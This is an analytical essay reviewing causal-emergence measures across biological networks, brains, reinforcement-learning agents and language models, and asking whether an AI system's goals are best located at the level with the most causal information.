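The number of recorded links also affects effectiveness. In a new calculation for a network of 4,000 proteins that all have the same number of partners, effectiveness falls from 0.77 to 0.72 when that number rises from about seven to about ten. A species could therefore look noisier just because biologists have studied it more thoroughly. Klein and colleagues tried to rule out such biases by limiting their main statistics to well-studied species and by comparing each network with randomised versions. Random networks with the same number of links per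 protein showed at most 3 per cent of the original gain.

That comparison is good evidence that the gain depends on how the links are arranged, but it doesn't show that the groups act as units inside a cell. Klein and colleagues hypothesize that the groups are related to the organism's functions. One could test this by checking whether the groups match known protein complexes.

### Training a gene network

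In a gene regulatory network, genes switch one another on and off. Hoel and Levin (2020), in *Emergence of informative higher scales in biological systems*, found groupings that raised EI in a network involved in mammalian heart development and in the largest connected part of the yeast network. They cautioned that the interpretation depends on where the data come from and what the network represents. This concern is especially serious for gene networks. Maizels and Briscoe (2026), in *Gene regulatory networks*, argue that researchers increasingly reduce such models to statistical correlations that miss the molecular causes, and they call for more sophisticated experiments that disturb the genes directly.

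Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025), in *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, asked instead whether learning changes a network's emergence. A simulated gene network can learn by association, much as Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a sound that had repeatedly come with food. If one stimulus triggers a response and another doesn't, presenting them together can make the second trigger the response by itself. Pigozzi and colleagues trained models of 29 biological networks in this way and measured how far each whole exceeded the sum of its parts, an approach related to synergy. Causal emergence rose after training. The networks responded in five distinct ways, which corresponded to biological categories but not to the usual measures of network structure.

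*Communications Biology* published a correction to the paper on 23 February 2026. The paper's database record, revised the same day, still gives the rise in emergence as the main finding, but the correction may have changed some of the numbers.

Pigozzi and colleagues write that learning can "reify the existence of an agent emerging over its parts". Their measure supports a weaker claim, because it scores the network as a whole and doesn't compare a description of an agent with a description of molecules. In models like these, training also changes the levels of the molecules but not the equations that govern them. The network can then visit different states, but its full transition matrix and its EI at every level stay the same. Similarly, switching the party lamp from lit to dark changes what an observer will see, but not the lamp's transition matrix.

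A follow-up, *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models*, showed that further stimuli could erase a network's memories without changing its connections, yet the gains in causal emergence remained. This weakens the link with learning even more, since the score doesn't track whether the network still remembers what it learned. It may reflect some other lasting effect of the training.

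### Brains after injury

Functional MRI follows brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. *Reduced emergent character of neural dynamics in patients with a disrupted connectome* (Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, 2023) reports functional MRI scans of 18 healthy people and 21 patients with lasting disorders of consciousness after severe brain injuries. Ten of the patients were unresponsive, and 11 showed occasional signs of awareness. For each pair of brain regions, Luppi and colleagues estimated the synergy between the regions' present and future activity, then averaged it over all pairs.

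The averages differed significantly across the three groups (p < 0.001), and in follow-up tests both patient groups had lower averages than the healthy people. The difference between the two patient groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.072). The main result held in several checks, including an adjustment for head movement, a different division of the brain into regions and a different way of calculating synergy. But the groups no longer differed significantly when Luppi and colleagues predicted activity eight seconds ahead instead of two.

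The study scores only the level of brain regions, so it can't show whether regions or the neurons within them carry more causal information. The scans are also observational, and Mediano and colleagues say that results from purely observational data should generally be read as claims about prediction. Luppi and colleagues went some way beyond observation by simulating brain activity on maps of the patients' damaged wiring. The simulations reproduced the changes seen in the scans, which supports damaged wiring as a cause of the reduced synergy, at least in the model.

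Averaging over pairs can also miss emergence entirely. Suppose three regions are each on or off and change at random, except that the number of regions that are on stays odd if it starts odd and even if it starts even. No pair predicts anything about its own future, so every pair has zero synergy, although the three regions together carry 1 bit of information about their future. Mediano and colleagues explain that brain studies have focused on pairs because there were no efficient estimators for larger groups.

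Luppi and colleagues trace the patients' deficit to downward causation, in which a collective feature predicts individual regions. They found no significant difference in causal decoupling, in which collective features predict one another. Earlier work on healthy brains measured decoupling. According to Mediano and colleagues, it increases from sensory and motor areas towards areas involved in complex thought, and from other primates to humans. "More emergence" therefore refers to different quantities in the two sets of results.

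### One school of fish, two answers

The choice of estimator can reverse a result even when the data and the proposed level stay the same. Sas and colleagues analysed recordings of ten fish swimming together in a tank, with the school's centre as the collective feature. The original test, Ψ, averaged −0.01 over six recordings and so detected no emergence. Ψ subtracts some information more than once, and the first correction for this raised the average to 0.98, which indicates emergence.

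For ten fish, the correction multiplies the information they are assumed to share by nine, so a shared amount of only about 0.11 changes the answer. The corrected score may be more accurate, since the fish visibly move as a group, but it depends heavily on a definition that counts even two unconnected switches as sharing information.

In simulated flocks, the corrections changed which behaviour looked most emergent. The original test favoured flocks that balanced order and disorder, but the fully corrected version gave the highest score to birds circling in a rigid formation.

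### Seven dimensions at rest

A computer can also search for a good coarse description instead of testing one that an analyst proposes. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) uses a neural network to compress brain activity into a few numbers, or dimensions, and learn how they change over time. According to *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, the training directly maximises EI. The analyst sets the number of dimensions and can compare the results for different settings.

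The data came from 830 people who watched the same film clip in a scanner. Causal emergence peaked when the description had a single dimension, and areas involved in advanced visual processing contributed most to that dimension. In scans of people at rest, the peak came at seven dimensions, the same as the number of subsystems in a standard brain atlas.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to finding a level that specialists already had reason to accept. In the macaque research that Mediano and colleagues review, the emergent feature was a brain signal that predicted the animal's hand movements. That signal has independent support, but the analysts chose it in advance because of its relation to the hand. Here the method compared several levels and selected seven by itself.

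Still, the only evidence is one matching number. Specialists don't agree that seven is the only correct number of networks, and the same atlas has a version with 17. The score is also an average per dimension, which favours small descriptions much as CP does. For example, seven independent numbers that carry 1 bit each would score lower than a single number that carries 1.2 bits, although together they carry almost six times as much information.

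The EI score comes from interventions on the learned model, not on anyone's brain. The model learned from people all watching the same film, so its single dimension may partly reflect that shared input rather than the effects of brain areas on one another. The resting scans avoid this problem. A stronger test would check whether each of the seven dimensions corresponds to one of the seven subsystems, and whether stimulating a subsystem changes the others as the model predicts.

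## What have the measures found in artificial neural networks?

Researchers can read and change any number in an artificial neural network, then rerun the network as often as they like. Nobody can do this with a brain, so artificial networks ought to be a better place to test causal emergence. In 2020, Marrow, Michaud and Hoel calculated EI between the layers of small networks as they learned. More recent work covers larger systems, including language models, but much of it measures synergy in recordings of network activity, as brain researchers do with recordings of brains.

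### Agents that learn from rewards

Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, followed up the gene-network study with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Their agents learned six tasks: balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, walking with three different robot bodies, and surviving in Crafter, a game like a two-dimensional Minecraft. For each task they used two learning algorithms, two network designs (one with memory, one without) and ten random starting points, which makes 240 training runs of a million steps each. They stopped each run at 21 points to record ten test episodes, 50,400 in all. (The paper gives the interval between stops as 5,000 steps, but 21 stops would fit an interval of 50,000.)

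Before an agent acts, its network turns what it observes into the activity of 64 neurons. Pigozzi and Levin measured how much the neurons' joint activity predicts about their own future beyond what the parts predict separately. There are about nine quintillion ways to split 64 neurons into two groups, so they used a shortcut from graph theory to choose one split. They then replaced each group with its average. Averaging can hide joint behaviour. If two neurons in a group always move in opposite directions by equal amounts, their average never changes.

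The paper also contains a faulty formula. For two variables that follow bell curves and have correlation ρ, the mutual information is

I = −½ ln(1 − ρ²),

but the printed version is −(1 − ρ²)/2, without the logarithm. Uncorrelated neurons would then share −0.5 units of information, although mutual information can't be negative. This may be only a misprint. The public code would show whether the calculations used the correct formula.

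Pigozzi and Levin first asked whether causal emergence changes in step with reward. They described how the emergence score changed using features such as its trend and number of peaks, reduced these features to two dimensions, and fitted a linear model that predicts reward from them. *Alignment* compares the direction in which predicted reward rises fastest with the direction in which the two-dimensional description moved. It ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction).

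| Task | Alignment over the whole run | Average alignment step by step |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pendulum | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Ant | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Walker2D | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Crafter | −0.95 | 0.00 |

One suggested explanation for the negative score in Crafter is a longer period of early exploration. But the hypothesis that successful agents align with reward has to explain that score, and a strongly negative score can't support the hypothesis as much as a strongly positive one.

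The positive scores are also weaker evidence than they appear. Alignment is positive whenever the fitted model predicts a higher reward at the end than at the start, so almost any measure that tracks an agent's reward will tend to score well when the agent improves. Causal emergence beat random projections, but its alignment scores did not differ significantly from those of standard measures such as the entropy or overall size of the neurons' activity.

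The prediction results are better evidence. Pigozzi and Levin trained a statistical model to predict each agent's final reward from the first fifth of its training. Causal emergence predicted the reward better than the best single standard measure in all six tasks. Against all the standard measures combined, it did worse in four tasks, equally well in one and better in one. Adding it to the combined measures improved the predictions in three tasks and made them no worse in the other three. So causal emergence seems to contain some useful information that the standard measures lack, and to summarise other information that they already contain. Pigozzi and Levin say that their results can't show whether causal emergence drives learning.

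The study also does not compare levels of description. It scores one layer of neurons against the layer's own parts, so even if high scores predicted success perfectly, they would not show whether the neurons, the layer or the whole agent gives the strongest causal model.

In *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) tested a specific coarse description of a network that learns to predict chaotic signals. The network has 500 units with fixed connections and a small trained layer that summarises them. The coarse description consists of three numbers that describe the trained layer, and they applied Ψ to it with a correction for information shared between pairs of units. The score fell during the first ten passes through the training data and then rose for the rest of training. When they scrambled the signals that the network had to predict, the score fell but didn't recover,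 which links the later rise to learning the task.

However, Ψ stayed negative throughout, so the test never established emergence. Rajpal and Goodman expected this because Ψ still subtracts much of the shared information too many times in a network of this size. They interpret only the changes in Ψ, but a negative Ψ might rise because the units share less information rather than because the whole carries more.

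Their second measure concerns multiple realisation. They trained networks with 100 different settings and measured how much the trained layer's accuracy revealed about the settings, compared with the raw activity of the units. On a scale where 1 means the accuracy reveals nothing, the score rose from 0.78 to 0.96, mostly before Ψ began to recover. Networks that differed in detail thus came to represent the signals about equally well.

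### Synergy inside language models

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its layers contain *attention heads*, components that carry information from one token to another. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) recorded the strength of each head's output while models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families wrote responses of 100 tokens. For a DeepSeek model, they instead recorded *experts*, larger blocks that the model switches on as needed. They then calculated the synergy and redundancy of every pair of heads or experts over time.

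Attention heads in the middle layers ranked high on synergy, and those near the input and output ranked high on redundancy. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues liken this to the human brain, where redundancy is highest in sensory and motor areas. In the model Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared gradually.

They also found that switching off the most synergistic heads changed the models' output more than switching off heads in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads lowered scores on a mathematics test more than adding noise to random or redundant heads. They then trained only half the heads of a small mathematics model. With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave better results than training the redundant half or a random half. With ordinary training on worked examples, the choice of half made no significant difference.

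These interventions show that the ranking picks out heads that matter, but not that they matter because of synergy. The highest-ranked heads are also mostly in the middle layers, so their position could explain the effect. A useful control would compare synergistic and redundant heads from the same layer.

The measure itself is another reason for caution. Under the paper's definition of redundancy, two unconnected switches that never change have 2 bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy, according to a new calculation. Two heads whose activity changes slowly and independently could therefore look highly synergistic. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis is limited because they reduced each head's output to a single number and left out the layers' other main components, which hold many of a model's parameters.

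### Ten agents and a hidden number

The system can also be a group of language models, with each model as a part. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents guess whole numbers that were supposed to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses or the size of the group, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth, so they need to behave differently from one another.

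Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first contained only the rules, the second gave each agent a personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. He then applied Ψ, with the group's error as the collective feature, and a separate test for synergy between pairs of agents.

Both tests found evidence of emergence with all three prompts, but only in the pooled results. On the first version of the Ψ test, about 3.5 per cent of groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance. But the combined evidence was very strong (p < 10⁻¹⁶), which suggests many small effects and few clear ones. A second version, corrected for bias, was also positive for every prompt. Riedl checked the results against simulated groups without coordination and against several ways of estimating entropy.

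The prompts changed how the groups coordinated. Sets of three agents reliably predicted the group's next error only with the third prompt, and even then they predicted no more than the best pair among them. Riedl attributes this stability to agents following the same overall signal, which makes their information redundant. The evidence from Ψ was also weakest for this prompt (p = 0.02), possibly because the test penalises shared information.

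Better coordination didn't clearly improve results. Success rates were similar for all three prompts, and neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but the two together did (p = 0.014). Three other large models showed similar evidence of emergence, while a small Llama model mostly failed to coordinate.

The game's design produces part of the collective effect. It adds up the guesses and gives every agent the result, so the total influences the next round. This doesn't make the synergy false, but the same ten agents might show much less of it in a task without a common signal. Riedl says that the results come from only one task and that synergy is not evidence of sophisticated thought.

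### Naming the coarse description

People who write about language models often use "emergence" in a different sense, to mean a sudden improvement as models grow. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives an example in which a model with 6 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, got 1 per cent of three-digit additions right. One with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Krakauer and colleagues argue that such an improvement isn't emergence just because it is sudden or surprising. Showing emergence requires, at a minimum, a coarse description of the network that is shorter than the full one and still predicts what the network will do.

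Fluid dynamics meets this standard for water, whose molecules are all alike. A trained network is a harder case because training adjusts each parameter separately, so there is no reason to expect a simple average to work. Krakauer and colleagues accept that trained systems can still have coarse properties of the right kind, but they want anyone making the claim to describe both those properties and the underlying mechanisms.

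Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a different minimum for claims of emergence: synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. They present this as a complement to methods that look for coarse variables. It makes claims testable, but the analyst must still choose the parts, the outcome and the timescale. Riedl and Rosas note that a "part" of a language model could be a neuron, an attention head, an expert or a layer.

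Requiring an explicit coarse description is the more useful of the two approaches for choosing a level. A synergy score for pairs of attention heads doesn't define coarse states that an experimenter could set, so it gives nothing to test by intervention. The group error in Riedl's game is at least a definite variable. An experimenter could produce the same total with different sets of guesses and check whether the next total depends on which set was used.

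### Too many groupings

Researchers need a transition matrix to compare levels directly with EI or CP. Jansma and Hoel assume that the microscale is well defined and that all its transition probabilities are known. A computer can calculate what follows any given state of an artificial network, but doing this for every state becomes impractical as the network grows. A network of 64 neurons that are each on or off already has about 18 quintillion states, and the neurons in actual networks take many more than two values.

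The number of groupings grows much faster than the number of states. Even the 32 states of five on/off neurons can be grouped in about 10²⁶ ways, and a computer checking a billion groupings per second would take about four billion years to check them all. According to Riedl and Rosas, a full information decomposition also becomes intractable at six variables.

A shortcut that skips some groupings may still find a good one, which is enough for many purposes. But it can't establish that one level is privileged, because a grouping it skipped might score higher.

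### States the network never meets

EI requires an experimenter to set every state equally often, and most states of a trained network may never occur in use. Suppose a layer has ten on/off neurons, which makes 1,024 patterns, but real inputs produce only eight of them. Each of the eight leads to a different pattern in the next layer. Now compare two networks that differ only in how they treat the other 1,016 patterns:

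- In the first, all the unused patterns lead to one further result, and the EI is 0.09 bits.
- In the second, every pattern leads to a different result, and the EI is 10 bits.

In normal use, if the eight patterns are equally common, both networks pass on exactly 3 bits. Their EI differs by a factor of more than 100 because of states that neither network ever enters. Language models have the same problem on a larger scale, since tokens drawn with equal probability almost always form gibberish.

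Jansma and Hoel defend equal shares by arguing that a causal analysis should treat all possible interventions equally. Unused states can matter, for instance when an attacker feeds a model strange inputs, but they may reveal little about how the network works the rest of the time. Using only the inputs that a network normally receives would avoid this problem, but the inputs would then match at every level, which would rule out any gain in bits.

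### Where the noise comes from

A *forward pass* is the calculation of a network's output from its input. It normally involves no chance, so its determinism is 1, and a coarse model can have a higher EI only by removing degeneracy. Networks often have a lot of degeneracy. For example, a common type of artificial neuron outputs 0 for every negative input and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Suppose such a neuron feeds its output back to itself and can take whole-number values from −3 to 3. Then −3, −2, −1 and 0 all lead to 0, and the detailed model has an EI of 1.66 bits. Grouping those four values raises the EI to 2 bits, but with matched inputs the detailed model also has an EI of 2 bits.

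When a language model writes, the forward pass produces a probability for each possible next token. Chance enters in a separate step, which draws one of them. Suppose a toy model always repeats its previous answer but has three words for yes ("yes", "yeah" and "yep") and one for no. Its transition matrix is that of the party lamp if it picks among the three at random, and that of the lamp that returns to red if it always picks "yes". Grouping the words by meaning raises EI from 0.81 bits to 1 in both cases, but the gain comes from noise in the first case and overlap in the second. A single setting, which controls the randomness, switches the model between the two.

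This gain depends on treating the latest word as the whole state. A real language model responds to the entire text so far, and after a token is added, the old text can always be recovered from the new one. EI is therefore already as high as the number of starting texts allows, and no grouping can raise it. This holds however randomly tokens are chosen, until the text becomes too long for the model and the oldest tokens drop out.

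The randomness may also disappear in a more detailed description. Computers usually draw tokens with a *pseudorandom number generator*, a fixed calculation whose results only look random. A model that includes the generator has no noise to remove, like the party lamp with a hidden loop of colours.

### Software or hardware?

The scores don't always rise from a computer's hardware to its software, as two invented machines show.

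The first machine simulates a switch that alternates between on and off. Each simulated step takes four clock ticks, so the hardware consists of a four-position counter and one stored bit. The second machine stores three copies of one bit. At each step, a circuit sets all three copies to the majority value, then each copy has a one-in-ten chance of flipping by accident. "Software" here means the simulated switch in the first machine and the majority value in the second.

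| Machine | Hardware EI (bits) | Hardware CP | Software EI (bits) | Software CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated switch, over one tick | 3 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Simulated switch, over four ticks | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bit stored in three copies | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

In the machine with reliable hardware, the software never scores higher than the hardware. At best it ties on CP, and Hoel's rule for ties then ranks the hardware first because it has more states. In the unreliable machine, the software scores clearly higher on CP. The hardware still scores slightly higher on EI, because a two-to-one vote is less reliable than a unanimous one and the majority value leaves out that difference. On both measures, which level scores higher depends on how reliable the hardware is, how much of it the modeller includes and how long a step lasts.

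A program can more easily qualify as a level of its own under the closure account, which Rosas, Geiger and colleagues built on the analogy with software, but only at the right timescale. The simulated switch is closed over four ticks, since knowing the counter doesn't help predict whether the switch will be on, but it isn't closed over one tick, because the switch changes only when the counter reaches its last position.

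Integrated information theory gives a very different answer, because in this theory causal power depends on physical connections and not on what runs virtually at a higher level (*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, 2025). *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares pairs of systems made of simple on/off units, where one system is a basic stored-program computer that fully reproduces the other's function. It concludes that two systems can do the same thing without having the same experience, whatever function the computer simulates. On this theory, a computer could simulate a person's behaviour, and possibly even the neurons in their brain, without replicating what the person experiences.

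Both accounts can be right about the same computer, because a simulation can copy a system's behaviour without copying its wiring. They conflict only over integrated information theory's exclusion rule, since the closure account allows the program and the hardware both to count. Findlay and colleagues' conclusion about experience also depends on accepting the theory, but testing whether a program is closed does not.

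The experiments on agents and language models can't settle this disagreement, because even the most detailed level they measure is software. An artificial neuron is a number in a computer's memory, and the same circuit may calculate thousands of these numbers in turn. Measuring synergy between the neurons shows how the simulated network behaves, but not how the chip's parts affect one another.

In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) show how much can depend on the choice of level. They sort theories of consciousness by the level of description each treats as critical, from outward behaviour to the way an organism interacts with its surroundings. They calculate that the probability that current language models are conscious ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how the levels are weighted and the evidence is interpreted. They warn that this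 range shows how sensitive the answer is to assumptions and is not an empirical estimate.

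## Are goals best attributed at the level with the most causal information?

Someone who wants to know what an AI system is trying to do can study its circuits, its internal activity, the text it writes or the team of programs it belongs to. If causation were strongest at one of these levels, that level might be the right place to look for a goal, depending partly on what a goal is.

### Two views of what a goal is

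Dennett described three ways to predict what a system will do. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) presents them as levels of abstraction. In the *physical stance*, we predict from the system's physical properties. In the *design stance*, we predict from how it is supposed to work. In the *intentional stance*, we treat it as having beliefs and desires, and expect it to do whatever should get it what it wants. On Dennett's view, a system has a goal if the intentional stance is a useful way to predict it, whether or not anyone can find the goal inside the system.

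On the rival view, a goal is an internal state that helps to produce behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Donald Davidson's version, in which to have an intention is to desire some end and have a belief about how to reach it. Many philosophers of action now doubt that intentions reduce to desires and beliefs, but they still give intentions a crucial role.

Suppose two robots drive to the same pharmacy every morning. One stores the address and plans a route, while the other replays a fixed list of turns. On a normal day, we can predict both by assuming that they want to reach the pharmacy, although only the first has an internal state that represents it. When roadworks block the usual street, the first robot finds a detour and the second stops at the barrier. Assuming that goal no longer predicts what the second robot does, so Dennett's intentional stance also distinguishes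 the two.

A contributor to *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter*, a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, similarly argues that an intentional description should match the real causes of behaviour as closely as possible if it has to work in new situations. The contributor still regards the intentional stance as the foundation of our idea of agency. Supporters of the two views can therefore recommend the same experiments but disagree about what the results mean.

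### Hoel's case for agents

Hoel argues that agents are real in *Agent Above, Atom Below*, the essay that borrows William James's example of Romeo. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If atoms did all the causal work in a person's body, the person would do none.
2. A coarse description can have a higher EI than a detailed one, so atoms don't always do all the work.
3. Agents are good candidates for such a gain. They keep replacing their parts, so a causal link between particular atoms soon breaks, while a link between larger states can last.
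4. Agents also reach the same end by different routes, and some of the causes of this behaviour lie in their surroundings.
5. A description of an agent's atoms therefore leaves out causal structure that a description of the agent includes.

Hoel concludes that describing an agent atom by atom will always be "a failure of causal model fitting". One reader objected that agents can't both emerge from microphysics and resist description in terms of it. Hoel replied that he didn't mean emergence as a historical process. A circuit made of simple logic gates can perform functions that no single gate performs, and he thinks agents emerge from atoms in the same sense.

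The fourth step makes agents harder to find than the other steps suggest. Hoel compares a brain in a body with a brain kept alive in a vat. He says some of the brain's causal relationships don't "locally supervene", meaning that nobody could discover them by examining the brain alone. If so, someone who calculates EI for a brain or an artificial neural network without its surroundings could miss the relationships that make its behaviour purposeful.

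In the same discussion, Hoel said that causal emergence can occur without purposive behaviour, but he doubts that purposive behaviour could exist without causal emergence. If he is right, a system that shows no gain in EI at a higher level has no goals, which is hard to accept. A robot whose hardware had no noise, and in which two different states never led to the same next state, would show no such gain, but it could still cross a room, avoid the furniture and plug itself in to recharge. Hoel would have to deny that the robot has purposes, or hold that the relevant microscale includes the messy room as well as the robot.

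Elsewhere in the replies, Hoel makes the more cautious claim that self-maintenance and purpose prime a system for causal emergence, which allows for exceptions.

### The argument applied to AI

A version for AI systems needs three premises:

1. An AI system's goals are among the causes of its behaviour.
2. Causes belong at the level where causation is strongest.
3. EI or a similar measure identifies that level.

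Together, the three premises imply that an AI system's goals belong at the level with the highest score. Even if all three are true, they tell us only where goals would be if the system had any.

Anyone who thinks of goals as internal states will accept the first premise, but on Dennett's view it holds only for some goals. On his view, the robot that replays a list of turns wants to reach the pharmacy, because assuming so predicts its route on most days. But the list causes each turn, and nothing in the robot represents the pharmacy, so it would be a mistake to look for the level where that goal acts as a cause.

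The other two premises are easier to judge with a system small enough that we can calculate its scores. All the scores below for the thermostat and railway are new calculations.

### A thermostat with a dial

Suppose a room can be at 17, 18, 19 or 20 degrees, and a thermostat brings it to 20 within one step from any of these states. Determinism and degeneracy are both 1, so EI is 0. Grouping the states can't raise EI, because every group leads to the one containing 20 degrees.

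This is an awkward start for the argument because EI treats the most obvious sign of a goal, reaching the same end from many starting points, as overlap and subtracts it. Hoel himself associates purposeful action with results that don't depend on the path. If a thermostat has even a minimal purpose, it is also a counterexample to Hoel's view that purposive behaviour requires causal emergence.

The result changes if the model includes a dial. The dial has two settings, 17 and 20, and stays wherever someone leaves it. The thermostat can now cool the room as well as heat it. Two settings and four temperatures make eight states, which lead to only two outcomes, with the dial and room both at 17 or both at 20.

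| Model | States | EI (bits) | CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial and temperature | 8 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Dial only | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature only | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The temperature-only model scores 0 because the present temperature doesn't help predict the next one unless we also know the dial setting. The dial-only model is a consistent coarse-graining, and of the 4,140 possible groupings, it is the only one with a CP of 1. The calculation selects the variable that holds the goal without using any information about what the dial is for, which is the best evidence for the third premise.

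CP accounts for only part of this, however. As with the four-sided die beside a light switch, both models have 1 bit, so CP rises only because there are fewer states.

### Points on a railway

Now suppose a train runs round a loop that divides at one place into four parallel tracks, which join again further on. A lever controls the points, the movable rails that send the train onto track 1 or track 4. The lever stays where someone leaves it. If someone puts the train on track 2 or 3, it will still take the track set by the lever on its next lap.

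The lever corresponds to the dial and the tracks to the temperatures, so the two systems have the same transition matrix. EI, CP and anything else we can calculate from the matrix alone must also be the same, so CP selects the lever as it selected the dial. Yet many people would say that the thermostat is trying, in some minimal sense, to keep the room at 20 degrees, while few would say that the points are trying to get the train onto track 4.

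Someone who follows Dennett can reply that the two systems deserve the same treatment. "It wants the room at 20" and "it wants the train on track 4" are equally good predictions, and equally unnecessary, since anyone who knows the position of the dial or lever can predict the result without mentioning wants. If goals are only useful ways of predicting behaviour, giving the same score to two systems with matching behaviour is not a flaw in a measure.

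This reply is reasonable, but it implies that goals are very common. Abel and colleagues point out that we could say a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 has the goal of doing so. We could even say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. To exclude such cases, we need a principle about which goals are meaningful, and the transition matrix doesn't contain one.

A critic of the reply can object that the thermostat has a sensor, so it heats a cold room and cools a warm one, while the railway points do the same thing whichever track the train came from. Adding each device's action to the model would give the two systems different matrices. But the modeller would add it because they already thought that responding to circumstances matters for having a goal.

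### A dial that slips

In the thermostat example, the variable that holds the goal is also the most reliable part of the system. Suppose instead that the dial slips to its other setting one time in ten, and that the thermostat has a light that turns on and off in alternate steps but doesn't affect the temperature.

The dial-only model now has a CP of 0.53. A model of the light alone has a CP of 1, higher than any other model, so the level with the highest CP leaves out the dial. Crediting several scales, as Jansma and Hoel do, doesn't help the dial-only model, because a finer model of the dial and the light together has a CP of 0.77.

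A variable can strongly influence a system's behaviour without being the most predictable thing in the system. A thermostat's dial may be loose, but it still sets the temperature at every step, and turning it is the way to change what the thermostat does. This matters for AI systems because their aims may change with a new instruction while some irrelevant internal counter remains perfectly predictable.

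### When the room warms slowly

The second premise, that causes belong where causation is strongest, also has a problem, because the comparison between levels can depend on the number of steps considered. In the reliable dial example, we can remove the light and let the room's temperature change by at most one degree per step. Over one step, the full model has an EI of 2.5 bits, because the next temperature depends on the present one as well as on the dial. The dial-only model still has 1 bit. Over three steps, both models have 1 bit, because the room has always reached the dial's temperature by then.

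Predicting a room's temperature a minute from now requires the thermostat's dial setting and the present temperature, but predicting it for this evening requires only the dial setting. The goal explains where the temperature ends up, but not how it gets there. Yablo's rule of proportionality, rather than a peak in EI, gives us a good reason to attribute the goal to the dial, and that reason depends on first choosing which effect to explain.

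CP does select the dial at both timescales, although the dial-only model discards 1.5 of the 2.5 bits over one step. A defender of the argument could therefore replace EI with CP, but would then have to explain why the slipping dial should rank below a light.

### Measures designed for agency

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three icy squares and chooses to go left or right. It lands on the side it chose three times in four, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, so going right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse will start going left.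 By contrast, a rock that happens to block a pipe won't adjust if someone widens the pipe.

The same approach can separate goals from means. Researchers cut a variable off from its later effects and check whether the mouse still responds to changes in it. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to how slippery the ice was. It would still respond to changes in the cheese, so the cheese is the goal.

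By this test, a finished thermostat isn't an agent. If someone replaces its heater with a cooler, it will keep switching the cooler on in a cold room. But the thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known it would control a cooler. Kenton and colleagues say that for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is likewise an agent and the finished network usually isn't. Language models complicate this distinction, because one that changes its moves after reading in its instructions that the controls are reversed has adapted without further training.

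MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a score. They suppose that a system is pursuing some goal, and consider models that pursue it with every possible level of skill but are otherwise as random as possible. They take the model that best predicts the system's choices and compare it with random guessing:

MEG = average log-probability under the best goal-seeking model − average log-probability under random guessing.

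MEG stands for *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. A mouse that can go left or right, and moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, has a MEG of −0.50 − (−0.69), or 0.19, using natural logarithms. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese explains its behaviour equally well.

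### Two mice with one matrix

These measures use information that EI and CP ignore. Suppose two mice are in separate corridors, each with cheese at one end. One mouse always goes to the end with the cheese, and the other always goes right. The cheese can start at either end and stays there. Each system has four states, given by the positions of the cheese and the mouse. The comparison below is a new calculation.

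| Measure | Mouse that follows the cheese | Mouse that always goes right |
|---|---|---|
| EI: full model, cheese position only | 1 bit, 1 bit | 1 bit, 1 bit |
| CP: full model, cheese position only | 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 1 |
| MEG, cheese equally often at each end | 0.69 | 0 |
| MEG, cheese always on the right | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Kenton and colleagues' test | Agent, if the cheese's position counts as a rule of the world | Not an agent |

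EI and CP can't distinguish the two mice because the mice's transition matrices differ only in how the states are labeled. When the cheese is on the left, one mouse always ends up on the left and the other always ends up on the right. Swapping the labels "left" and "right" for the mouse's position in those states turns one matrix into the other. The scores don't depend on which states include a mouse eating cheese.

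MEG gives the two mice different scores only if the cheese moves. If the cheese is always on the right, both mice behave the same way and get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes behaviour in a particular range of conditions, and suggest that testing under interventions might solve this problem.

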